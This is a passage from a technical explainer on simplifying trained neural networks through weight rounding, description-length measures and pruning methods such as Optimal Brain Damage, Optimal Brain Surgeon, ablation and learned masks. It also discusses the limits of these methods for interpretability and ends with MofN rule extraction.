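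The third approach is to adjust the free weights to offset the effect of rounding. If rounding moves the first weight in the example up by 0.05, the second can move down by 0.0495, and the estimated rise in loss falls from 0.0125 to 0.00025. The same calculation applies to removing a weight, which is the same as rounding it to 0. However, this adjustment can move a free weight away from a round value it was already close to.

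Subia-Waud and Dasmahapatra deal with this by fixing the weights in stages. They start with a trained network and repeat the following cycle ten times:

- They propose a set of values, mostly powers of two, and find the one that is nearest to the most free weights.
- They sort the free weights by relative distance from that value, and fix as many as they can while keeping the average relative distance below a limit δ. If no weight qualifies, they also allow sums of two or more powers of two.
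- They repeat this with further values until they have fixed the planned share of the weights for that cycle.
- They retrain the free weights for three passes through the data, with a penalty that pulls each one towards a nearby allowed value.

Weights below a small cutoff become 0, and once a weight is fixed, it never changes. The limit on how far a weight can move is looser in the early cycles, when many weights are still free to compensate for the resulting errors.

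They applied the method to classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Network | Distinct values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,756,029 | 68.9% |
| δ = 0.0075 | 193 | 70.3% |
| δ = 0.01 | 164 | 69.7% |
| δ = 0.015 | 90 | 67.3% |

Most of the weights in such a network share four values. But two of the rounded networks are more accurate than the original, so they must give different answers on some of the photographs. The difference in accuracy means that the network with 164 values disagrees with the original on at least 0.8% of them. The true figure is probably higher, given thirty passes of retraining, but the paper measures only accuracy. The result is also unreadable, since the network still has millions of connections.

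### An 8-bit adder rounded during training

Rounding the weights of a much smaller network can reveal how it computes its answers. In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Primozic trained networks to add two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255). The network had sixteen inputs, one for each binary digit, with -1 standing for 0 and +1 for 1. Its eight outputs gave the binary digits of the sum, and sums above 255 wrapped around, so 256 became 0.

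Primozic expected the network to imitate the circuit in a computer, which adds one pair of digits at a time and carries to the next. A long carry has to pass through every digit, so this seemed to need at least eight layers. Yet the network kept working as Primozic removed layers and units, down to three layers with 12, 10 and 8 units. It then had 422 parameters:

```
first layer:   16*12 weights + 12 biases = 204
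second layer:  12*10 weights + 10 biases = 130
third layer:   10*8  weights +  8 biases =  88
```

The first layer used an activation function Primozic designed, shaped like a single flattened sine wave, rather than ReLU. The other layers used tanh.

Primozic could not understand the 422 parameters at first, but noticed that many of them were close to values such as 0, 1, 0.5 and -0.25. Primozic then periodically interrupted training, moved every parameter within a threshold of a round value to that value, and resumed training so that the other parameters could adjust. After several repetitions, the network again gave perfect answers, and a pattern had appeared in the first layer. The weights doubled from one binary digit to the next, and digits in the same position in the two input numbers mostly had matching weights.

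One unit, for example, has weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the first three digits of each number. Suppose these are the ones, twos and fours digits, and call the numbers they form n and m. With digits coded as -1 and +1, their contribution to the unit's total is

```
0.5*(n + m) - 3.5
```

This rises by 0.5 whenever n + m rises by 1, so the unit adds n and m, without carrying, before it applies its activation function.

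The doubling reminded Primozic of a digital-to-analog converter, the circuit that turns the binary numbers in an audio file into a voltage. It can use resistors whose values double from digit to digit, so each digit contributes in proportion to its place value. On this reading, the first layer turns the sum into one continuous quantity, which its activation function then turns into waves. When Primozic plotted the values of three units as the sum increased, they rose and fell with periods of 8, 4 and 32. Each digit of a binary number also alternates at regular intervals as one counts up, so some outputs need little more than one such wave. The later layers combine the waves and flatten their peaks, which pushes the outputs towards -1 and +1.

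A second experiment supports this reading. Primozic replaced the special activation function with an ordinary sine and retrained the network. The new network worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π.

But 65 of the 192 weights in the first layer remained unrounded, with values such as 0.1942478 and -0.2293. Some of these show the doubling just as clearly. One unit has weights of 0.367, 0.730 and 1.456 for the first three digits, which are close to 1, 2 and 4 times 0.365. Doubling is a ratio, so it can be visible at any scale. Other weights don't fit the pattern. In the unit with 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the weights for the fourth digits of the two numbers are 1.06 and -1, but doubling would make both 2.

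Training continued between rounds of rounding, so the network Primozic read differs from the one that first learned to add. The many values close to round numbers suggest that the first network may have used the same method, but the published weights can't confirm this because Primozic's rounding had repeatedly nudged them towards simple values.

The test of the answers was also incomplete. Primozic checked accuracy on "all 32,385 possible input combinations", but two 8-bit numbers can form 256 × 256 = 65,536 ordered pairs. The smaller figure equals 255 × 254 / 2, the number of ways to choose two different numbers from 1 to 255 when order doesn't matter. If the count arose that way, the test left out zero, pairs of equal numbers, and one order of every other pair. Order could matter because the weights for the two numbers are not identical. Running the network on all 65,536 pairs would take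 a moment and show whether it answers them all correctly.

### Round weights as short descriptions

A more principled way to decide whether a weight is simple enough is to count the bits needed to write it down. Subia-Waud and Dasmahapatra retell a thought experiment that Hinton and van Camp introduced in 1993. Alice has a set of inputs, and Bob wants to send her the right answers. He can send her a network and a list of corrections to its predictions. A more detailed network takes more bits to send but needs fewer corrections. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

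The cost of the corrections is the usual cross-entropy loss, added up over the examples and measured in bits. The cost of the network depends on how Bob writes the weights. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, write each weight as a sign and a fraction. The sign takes one bit. Each whole number n in the fraction consists of a run of ones that announces its length (log2 n of them, rounded up), a zero, and then n itself in binary. Under this scheme the costs are:

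| Weight | Fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 12 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50000 | 57 |
| 0.9973 | 9973/10000 | 59 |

Rounding 0.9973 to 1 saves 54 bits. With 10,000 examples, the change shortens the whole message if it raises the average loss by less than 0.0054 bits per example. The same saving offsets a smaller increase in average loss when there are more examples.

Common penalties such as L1 and L2, a similar penalty on the weights' squares, measure how large the weights are, not how many digits they need. Both are lower for 0.9973 than for 1, and lower for 0.02234 than for 0.1. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, point out that a small weight with many digits can contain a lot of information. In principle, a single weight could encode an entire body of text.

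Another approach favours weights with similar values instead of short ones. *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1992) describes the weights with a mixture of several bell curves. The penalty is low for a weight near the centre of a narrow curve. Training pulls each weight towards the centre of the curve that best accounts for it, and also moves and narrows the curves to fit the weights. The shared values need not be round, but a reader who finds thirty weights near 0.73 can treat them as one number.

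The conference paper *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures* tested this on a small task. The network received a random string of ten bits and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. It trained on only 100 examples. An ordinary network got all of these right but only 67.3% of new ones. A penalty that shrinks small weights towards zero raised the score on new examples to 89.8%, and the mixture of bell curves raised it to 97.1%. In a typical solution the weights formed five distinct clusters, none of them centred on zero. On a second task, predicting the number of sunspots, the clusters were centred near zero, so whether small weights are dispensable depends on the task.

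### Networks trained to have short weights

Lan and colleagues minimized the length of the whole message directly. They used a genetic algorithm because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes, so the loss has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. The algorithm kept a population of 125,000 networks, randomly changed their fractions, connections and activation functions, and retained the networks with the shortest messages.

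The resulting networks were small enough to prove correct. One of them adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at every step from the right. Here are its units, with descriptive names:

```
sum(t)    = carry(t-1) + n(t) + m(t)
carry(t)  = floor( sum(t) / 2 )
output(t) = sum(t) - 2*carry(t)
```

To add 3 and 1, the network first receives the digits 1 and 1. They sum to 2, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, also sum to 2 with the carry, so it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The last step outputs 1, giving 100, which is 4 in binary. This is the method taught in school, and the proof covers numbers of any length. The network was trained on only 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. The best conventional recurrent network scored 79.4% on larger numbers.

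The same study compared different penalties on another task, with the same genetic algorithm each time. The network had to predict the next symbol in strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

| What the search minimized | Hidden units | Connections | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction loss only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| prediction loss + L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
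| prediction loss + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| prediction loss + length of the network | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The best possible loss is 0.258. An infinite loss means the network gave a probability of 0 to a symbol that occurred. The winning network's single hidden unit is a counter. Each a adds 2 and a constant subtracts 1 at every step, so the count goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b.

The method depends on the search finding a good network. On strings that mix two kinds of nested brackets, the search settled on a network with a longer message than that of a network the researchers had built by hand.

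Abudy and colleagues tested whether further training preserves weights that are already perfect and simple. They started from networks that solved six such tasks exactly. They could apply ordinary gradient descent to three of the tasks, where it moved the weights away from their perfect values and made the networks worse on new data. L1 and L2 penalties did not prevent this. A finite set of examples always contains accidental patterns, and small changes to the weights can fit them. Retraining can therefore undo the rounding, unless the rounded weights stay fixed, as in *Weight Fixing Networks*, or the rounding is repeated, as in Primozic's adder.

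When the search minimized description length, it mostly kept the perfect networks or shortened them, though the shorter networks were not always equivalent to the originals. One network for a toy fragment of English shrank from 870 bits to 414, but its loss on new sentences was 2% above the best possible, and it gave a probability of 0 to a word that could come next. The training examples did not contain enough evidence to justify keeping the missing bits.

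### Tolerance to rounding as a measure of complexity

By the same reasoning, flat directions take fewer bits to describe than steep ones. Near a minimum, an error of e along a direction with second derivative h raises the loss by about ½he². If we allow the loss to rise by ε, the largest tolerable error is e = √(2ε/h). When ε is 0.005, this is 0.01 for h = 100 and 0.1 for h = 1. The flatter direction needs one fewer decimal digit, which saves about 3.3 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this idea in 1997 to measure a trained network's complexity. By their measure, a network at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low over a wide region, is simple because its weights don't need much precision.

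Urdshals, Lau and colleagues argue in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that second derivatives are the wrong thing to measure in neural networks. The classical theory assumes that different weights always give different functions, but rescaling can change the weights without changing the function. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss depends on a weight as w^4, the second derivative at w = 0 is 0, so the formula sets no limit on how far the weight can move. But if the loss may rise by at most ε = 0.0001, the weight can move by only 0.1.

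They instead measure how the volume of the tolerable region shrinks as ε does. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, the volume is proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For one weight, λ is ½ if the loss rises as w², ¼ if it rises as w^4, and 0 if the weight has no effect. A network with d weights then needs roughly

```
(λ/d) * log2(1/ε)   bits per weight
```

They call this step less formal than the rest of the argument because it compares the volume of a grid cell with the volume of the region without checking that the cell fits inside.

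To test the prediction, they rounded Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using versions saved at different points in training. They rounded all the weights at once to an evenly spaced grid that included 0, clipped the largest weights, and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the number of bits needed rose linearly with the estimated λ. The fit was very close (R² = 0.98) but left out some of the saved versions.

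The allowed rise in loss was large. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.5 typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 40%, so many of the model's answers could change. The estimate of λ is also sensitive to its settings. It is based on how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly near their trained values, which is similar to testing the effect of rounding, so some correlation is to be expected. The direction of the trend is still useful to anyone who hopes to round a trained model, because λ grew during training and later versions of the model needed finer grids than earlier ones.

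## Removing weights that do not contribute

Rounding sometimes changes a weight to 0, which removes its connection. Pruning removes connections deliberately, which requires a way to identify the weights the network can do without. Testing every combination is impossible even for a small network, since 400 weights have 2^400 subsets. Researchers usually score each weight separately and remove those with the lowest scores. All the common scores can lead to removing the wrong weights, for different reasons.

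### Removing h3 from the a-and-b network

In the a-and-b network, the unit h3 adds 0.0006a + 0.0003b to the output. If a and b are at most 3, deleting h3 lowers y by at most 0.0027. The smallest margin on the sixteen pairs is 0.42, so no answer changes.

The effect grows with larger inputs. At (20, 20), deleting h3 lowers y from 0.508 to 0.490, which changes the answer from "they differ" to "they are equal". The new answer happens to be right.

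This bound was easy to find because h3 feeds the output directly and its value is a simple sum. For a weight deep inside a larger network, we need a more general test.

### Size and slope

The simplest method is to remove the weights closest to 0. But a weight's size depends on the arbitrary scale of the units, as Cha and colleagues' experiments with rescaled networks showed. In the original a-and-b network, for instance, this method would remove h2's outgoing weight of 0.49 before h4's 0.7, even though h4 never fires and the network needs h2.

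Size can mislead even when the scale isn't the problem. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trained small networks on ten examples in which input A always determined the answer and inputs B and C were only correlated with it. These are the averages over 100 networks:

| Input | Correlation with the answer | Weight | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.23 | -0.03 |
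| C | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | -0.01 | -0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, so B has a substantial weight although the network hardly needs it.

The last column comes from a test based on slopes. Mozer and Smolensky define a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. Measuring this directly takes a separate run through the data for every unit. To avoid that, they multiply each unit's value by an imaginary gate α, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is gone. The slope of the error at α = 1 then gives an estimate of what closing the gate would cost. The same idea applied to a single weight gives

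```
loss without w - loss with w  ≈  -w * (slope of the loss with respect to w)
```

This is the gradient times the weight, with the sign reversed. One backward pass computes it for all the weights.

But at a minimum of the loss the slopes are 0, so the estimate is 0 for every weight, including the essential ones. Mozer and Smolensky found a version of this problem in a network that had learned a rule with one exception. Its output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule, which is enough for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the exception. With the squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, although the rule unit mattered more. The network had learned the exception last, so most of the remaining error, and therefore most of the slope, came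 from that one case. With the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink near the target, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

### Optimal Brain Damage

When the slopes are 0, the curvature of the loss still distinguishes one weight from another. Removing weight q changes it by -w_q, and putting this change into the second-order expansion from the previous section gives

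```
saliency of weight q = ½ * H_qq * w_q²
```

Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed this formula in *Optimal Brain Damage*. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the weights don't interact, so removing several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. The last assumption saves a great deal of computation because only the diagonal of H is needed. Their network had about 2,600 parameters, so the full table H would have had about 6.5 million entries, while computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

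The network read handwritten digits from postal addresses. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the neglected interactions between parameters had become important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 60% of the parameters and keep almost the same performance.

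They also used the saliencies to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, and found that they could remove its whole second-to-last layer. Removing it multiplied the squared error on the training examples by ten and raised it by 50% on the test examples, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the interactions and let the other weights adjust when one is removed. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses H^-1, the inverse of H:

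```
saliency of weight q     = w_q² / (2 * [H^-1]_qq)
change to all the weights = -(w_q / [H^-1]_qq) * (column q of H^-1)
```

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, with

```
H    = [ 1.0  0.9 ]        H^-1 = [  5.26  -4.74 ]
       [ 0.9  1.0 ]               [ -4.74   5.26 ]
```

Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, while Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 1 / (2 × 5.26) = 0.095. Optimal Brain Surgeon then removes the first weight by changing it by -1, and raises the second by 4.74/5.26 = 0.9, from 1 to 1.9.

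| Removed | Change to the other weight | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| one weight | none | 0.5 |
| one weight | up by 0.9 | 0.095 |
| both weights | - | 1.9 |

The last row shows that adding separate scores can badly underestimate the effect of removing several weights. The two Optimal Brain Damage saliencies sum to 1.0, but removing both weights raises the loss by 1.9. Removing one weight with Optimal Brain Surgeon raises the loss by 0.095, and then removing the other raises it by a further 1.805. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, notes that removing the weight with the lowest score can make the next one much more important. *S³* (2026) gives versions of both formulas for removing a block of weights at once. The Optimal Brain Surgeon version, applied to both weights as one block, gives the correct 1.9.

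Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights and biases to perfectly solve XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They then compared three methods of choosing one weight to remove, which were picking the smallest weight, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. Each method selected a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the task, and the other two failed even after retraining. When training began from other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes selected a correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

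It also removed most of the weights from networks trained on the three MONK's problems, a set of benchmarks generated from logical rules:

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

On the third problem, the networks before and after pruning could still disagree on up to 5.6% of the test cases.

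For large networks, H is too big to store or invert. The usual solution, described in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025), is to prune one layer at a time and try to preserve that layer's output instead of the final loss. H_ij is then twice the sum of input i times input j over a set of examples, so it is large when the two inputs rise and fall together.

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes the same approach for recurrent networks. All units in a recurrent layer receive the same inputs, so they can share one table. A network with 32 hidden units has 1,024 weights between them. A full H would have more than a million entries, but here it is 32 copies of one 32-by-32 table. After removing the weights with the lowest saliency, the method shifts their contribution onto remaining inputs that are correlated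 with the removed ones.

This compensation helps preserve the output but can mislead a reader about how the original network worked. In the two-weight example, the original unit computes x1 + x2, and the pruned unit computes 1.9 × x2. They nearly agree as long as the inputs rise and fall together, but when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the original gives 1 and the pruned unit gives 0. Someone who reads only the pruned network would conclude that x1 doesn't matter, although the original weighted x1 and x2 equally.

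### Switching a part off, and what to put in its place

The most direct test is to ablate a weight or unit and run the network again. Le Cun and colleagues considered this too laborious for 2,600 parameters, but it is easy for a small network on a modern computer. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, but the experimenter has to choose what to replace the ablated part with.

A unit that always has the value 5 and has an outgoing weight of 0.2 adds 1 to the next total whatever the input, so it carries no information about the input. Setting it to 0 lowers that total by 1 and may change many answers. Setting it to its average, 5, changes nothing, and we can then delete the unit and add 1 to the next bias. Replacing h3 in the a-and-b network with its average over the sixteen pairs also halves the largest error, from 0.0027 to 0.00135.

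The average can be a bad choice too. If a unit is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, its average is 5, which the later layers never normally receive. A third option is to use the unit's value from another input. The network does produce this value, but the result depends on which input is chosen.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) removed connections from transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and found that no single way of replacing the removed values was best for every task. In a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, borrowing values from altered inputs left 98 connections, and setting values to 0 left 177. The larger subnetwork also matched the original less closely, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities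 differ) of 3.35, against 0.67 for the smaller one. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, setting values to 0 recovered exactly the right connections, and borrowing values did poorly.

Ablation can also remove parts that the original network uses. Some parts of a language model make the right answer less likely, so removing them improves the score. When Conmy and colleagues judged removals on one task by how much higher the model scored the right answer than a wrong one, their method never kept these parts, however strict the threshold. When they used the KL divergence instead, the method kept them only at a very strict threshold, which also kept many other connections. An analysis meant to explain the original network should therefore count any change in the output, including an improvement.

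### Masks learned by gradient descent

Instead of scoring weights one at a time, we can have gradient descent choose among them all together. Each weight w gets a multiplier m between 0 and 1, called its mask. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimize

```
loss with every w replaced by m*w  +  λ * (sum of the masks)
```

The second term pushes every mask towards 0, while the loss keeps a mask high if the network needs its weight. A larger λ leaves fewer weights. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1, and the weights with a mask of 0 are removed.

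Learning the masks together takes interactions into account, but rounding them can undo the result. Suppose two identical units each add 1 to a score, and the answer is yes if the score exceeds 0.5. Masks of 0.3 and 0.3 give a score of 0.6, so the answer is yes, but both masks round to 0 and the answer becomes no. Masks of 0.6 and 0 would round to 1 and 0 and keep the answer yes, but the penalty is the same for both pairs, so training can end with either.

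Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, and it can produce behaviour the network didn't have. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by shuffling weights inside a trained transformer until it could no longer do its task. They then searched the shuffled network for a subnetwork that matched the original. The match was worse than in the trained network, but learned masks still improved it, especially when zeros replaced the removed parts. Running the same search on a shuffled copy is a useful control, because a subnetwork also found there is no evidence of how the trained network works.

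### Why single removals mislead

Without masks, the two identical units from the earlier example together bring the score to 2. Removing either one leaves a score of 1, which still exceeds 0.5, so neither appears to matter when units are tested one at a time. Removing both brings the score to 0 and changes the answer. Conversely, if one unit always adds 5 and another always subtracts 5, removing either one alone does great damage, but removing both has no effect.

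A greedy algorithm avoids the first mistake by testing each weight in the network that remains after the earlier removals:

```
start with the full network
for each weight, in some chosen order:
    remove it
    if the output has changed by less than a threshold:
        leave it out
    else:
        put it back
```

When two units are identical, a procedure that tests them one at a time removes whichever comes first and keeps the other. The network still gives the same answers, but the simplified version doesn't show that the original had two units for the job. Conmy and colleagues point out that their methods fail in this way on OR gates, where either of two inputs is enough to turn the output on.

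The order can also change how many units survive. Suppose units p, q and r add 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 to the score, the threshold is again 0.5, and the algorithm removes any unit it can without changing the answer. If it starts with p, the score falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and p is removed. Removing q or r would then lower the score to 0.3, so both stay. If it starts with q, it removes both q and r, and p stays. A reader would conclude from the first result that the answer depends on two weak signals added together, and from the second that it depends on one strong signal.

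Conmy and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to remove connections between parts of a transformer, working backwards from the output. In one task on the language model GPT-2 Small, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But in another experiment, the order in which it visited the parts of each layer affected the results.

The algorithm compares each new subnetwork's divergence from the original network with the previous subnetwork's divergence. Small changes can therefore build up over many removals unless the total divergence is also limited.

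### Self-repair

In language models, removing a part can also change what the later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Every layer adds to these numbers, and the model computes its scores for possible next words from the final totals. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other words. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own addition raises the score of the correct next word. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the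 score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several models, using a million words and word pieces of ordinary text for most of the models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

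Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from a rescaling step. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final total by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger, even though no other part of the model has changed what it does. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score of 10, removing it lowers the score to 9.5. A 2% rise in scale then brings the score up to 9.69, so the net drop is about 0.31.

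Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the rest is equally passive. Suppose one part adds 2 to a score and a later part subtracts half of whatever the first part adds, for a total of 1. If we ablate the first part, the later part has nothing to subtract, and the total is 0. The score has fallen by 1 instead of 2, so the later part appears to have compensated, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

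To tell counterweights from backups, researchers had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to the values they would have had for the opposite statement. A counterweight would respond in proportion to the change, while a backup would do nothing at first and then switch on. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 as counterweights and 16 in the same direction as the main neurons. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at two settings in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

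This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. But the researchers chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The two studies changed the models differently, though, and swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one doesn't necessarily shrink the total the way removing a head does.

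Whichever explanation is right, a small drop in the score after an ablation doesn't show that the part was unimportant. The part may have contributed a lot while something else offset its contribution.

### Many subnetworks can pass the same test

Even an exhaustive search may find more than one subnetwork that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible subnetwork with the rest removed, and 85 of them always gave the right answer.

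They then tried to read each of these as a logic circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every hidden unit. An assignment was valid if every unit's values always matched its assigned operation. On average, each of the 85 subnetworks had about 536 valid assignments. XOR has several logical forms, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The rounded a-and-b network uses the second form when its inputs are 0 or 1, since h1 detects a without b and h2 detects b without a.

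The ambiguity grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are lower limits because the researchers tested only subnetworks that left out more than 30% of the parts. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of readings, but not to one.

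They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, with three, three, three and one units, contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

The totals may overstate how varied the subnetworks are. A valid subnetwork did not have to be as small as possible, so two of them can differ only by a connection that has no effect. Choosing the smallest would remove many of these near-duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation in their experiments. Ablating a subnetwork's units in the original network can test whether the original depends on them.

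### Whether pruning has made networks easier to read

Early researchers such as Mozer and Smolensky hoped to describe a network with a few rules instead of many parameters. For that purpose, they were willing to choose a simple network that was right 95% of the time over a complex one that was always right. Removing the exception unit from their rule-and-exception network leaves the rule "A and B", which is wrong on one input in 16.

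They also trained networks to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound, using seven features of each train. Either of two pairs of features is enough, one being a long car and a triangular load, and the other an open car and white wheels. After training, they repeatedly removed the least relevant input and retrained the network. In all 100 runs, this left one of the two sufficient pairs, which random removal would do only 9.5% of the time. Which pair remained depended on the run. Rules based on the two pairs both fit the drawings, but they could disagree about a new train with a long car, a triangular load, no open car and no white wheels.

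Hassibi and Stork suggested that the networks they pruned, which were trained on the MONK's problems, were simple enough for someone to recover the logical rules behind the data, but they did not extract the rules themselves. Three decades later, Conmy and colleagues described progress in using pruning for interpretability as limited.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested how pruning affects interpretability in ResNet-50, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. Pruning might make the network easier to interpret by removing clutter, or harder by forcing several concepts into the same units, or it might make no difference. Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. To measure interpretability, they compared the image regions where each unit was most active with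 regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. A unit counted as interpretable if its overlap with some concept (the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover) was above 5%.

Pruning never increased the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 examined. That number stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy as more weights were removed.

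This measure covers only what individual units respond to, so it can miss that removing weights makes a computation easier to trace. A unit with ten incoming connections is easier to follow than one with a thousand, even if both respond to the same concept. The retraining also changed some units. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, so only a little over half of the originally interpretable units had kept their concept.

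Drawing a pruned network as a graph gives a better idea of whether someone can follow its connections. Researchers tried this with a small MNIST classifier that had two hidden layers of 32 units, 26,432 weights and an accuracy above 95%. Pruning it to 539 weights lowered its accuracy to 90.5%, so the pruned network must have disagreed with the original on at least 4.5% of the test images. The graph still had 963 points and 1,173 lines, and the researchers found it hard to learn anything from it.

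They got a clearer picture by pruning only the later layers and leaving the first alone. Each unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a small image that shows which parts of a digit raise or lower the unit's value. This network kept 95% of its weights and was 93.5% accurate, but its graph was much simpler. The graph showed, for example, that the score for the digit 2 was the same for every image, so the network answered "2" only when the scores for all the other digits were low enough. Ranked by the number of remaining weights, this network would have seemed far less readable than the one with 539.

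The same approach failed on a convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position in an image. With only 187 weights left and accuracy down to 80%, the graph for a single digit's score still had 1,659 points.

Pruning worked better on CartPole, an exercise in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart. The pruned network had no connection from the cart's velocity and still achieved the maximum score, so a network can balance the pole without that input. To find out whether the original network used the velocity, one would have to replace that input and see whether the original network's actions changed.

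## From simplified weights to rules and programs

Rounding and pruning leave a shorter list of simpler numbers, but someone still has to work out what those numbers compute. Several methods automate part of this work and produce a written rule or a program. They differ in how much they change the network first, so the result may describe either the original trained network or a version altered to be readable.

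### Reading a unit as "at least M of N"

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turn each unit of a network into a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". They call the method MofN. Here is an invented unit with seven conditions as inputs, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The unit is on when its total is above 0:

```
total = 4.1A + 3.9B + 4.2C + 3.8D + 0.3E + 0.4F + 0.2G - 9.7
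```

The first step groups similar weights. A, B, C and D form one group, and E, F and G form another. The second step replaces every weight with its group's average, which is 4.0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

The third step looks for groups that never change whether the unit is on. E, F and G can add at most 0.9 to the total:

| How many of A to D are true | Total if E, F, G are all false | Total if E, F, G are all true |
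|---|---|---|
| 0 | -9.7 | -8.8 |
| 1 | -5.7 | -4.8 |
| 2 | -1.7 | -0.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The sign is the same in both columns of every row, so the second group can be removed. If the bias were -8.5, the group would have to stay, because the total with two strong conditions would be -0.5 without E, F and G and 0.4 with them.

The fourth step holds the weights fixed and retrains the biases. If E, F and G were each true half the time, they added 0.45 on average, and a bias of -9.25 makes up for their removal. The unit is now on when 4.0 times the number of true conditions exceeds 9.25, which means when that number is above 2.3. The last step writes this as a rule:

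```
on if at least 3 of {A, B, C, D} are true
```

For this unit, the rule gives the same answer as the original weights on all 128 combinations of inputs. It is also shorter than ordinary if-then rules, which would need four lines, one for each way to choose three conditions from four. Expressing "at least 5 of 10" that way would take 252 lines.

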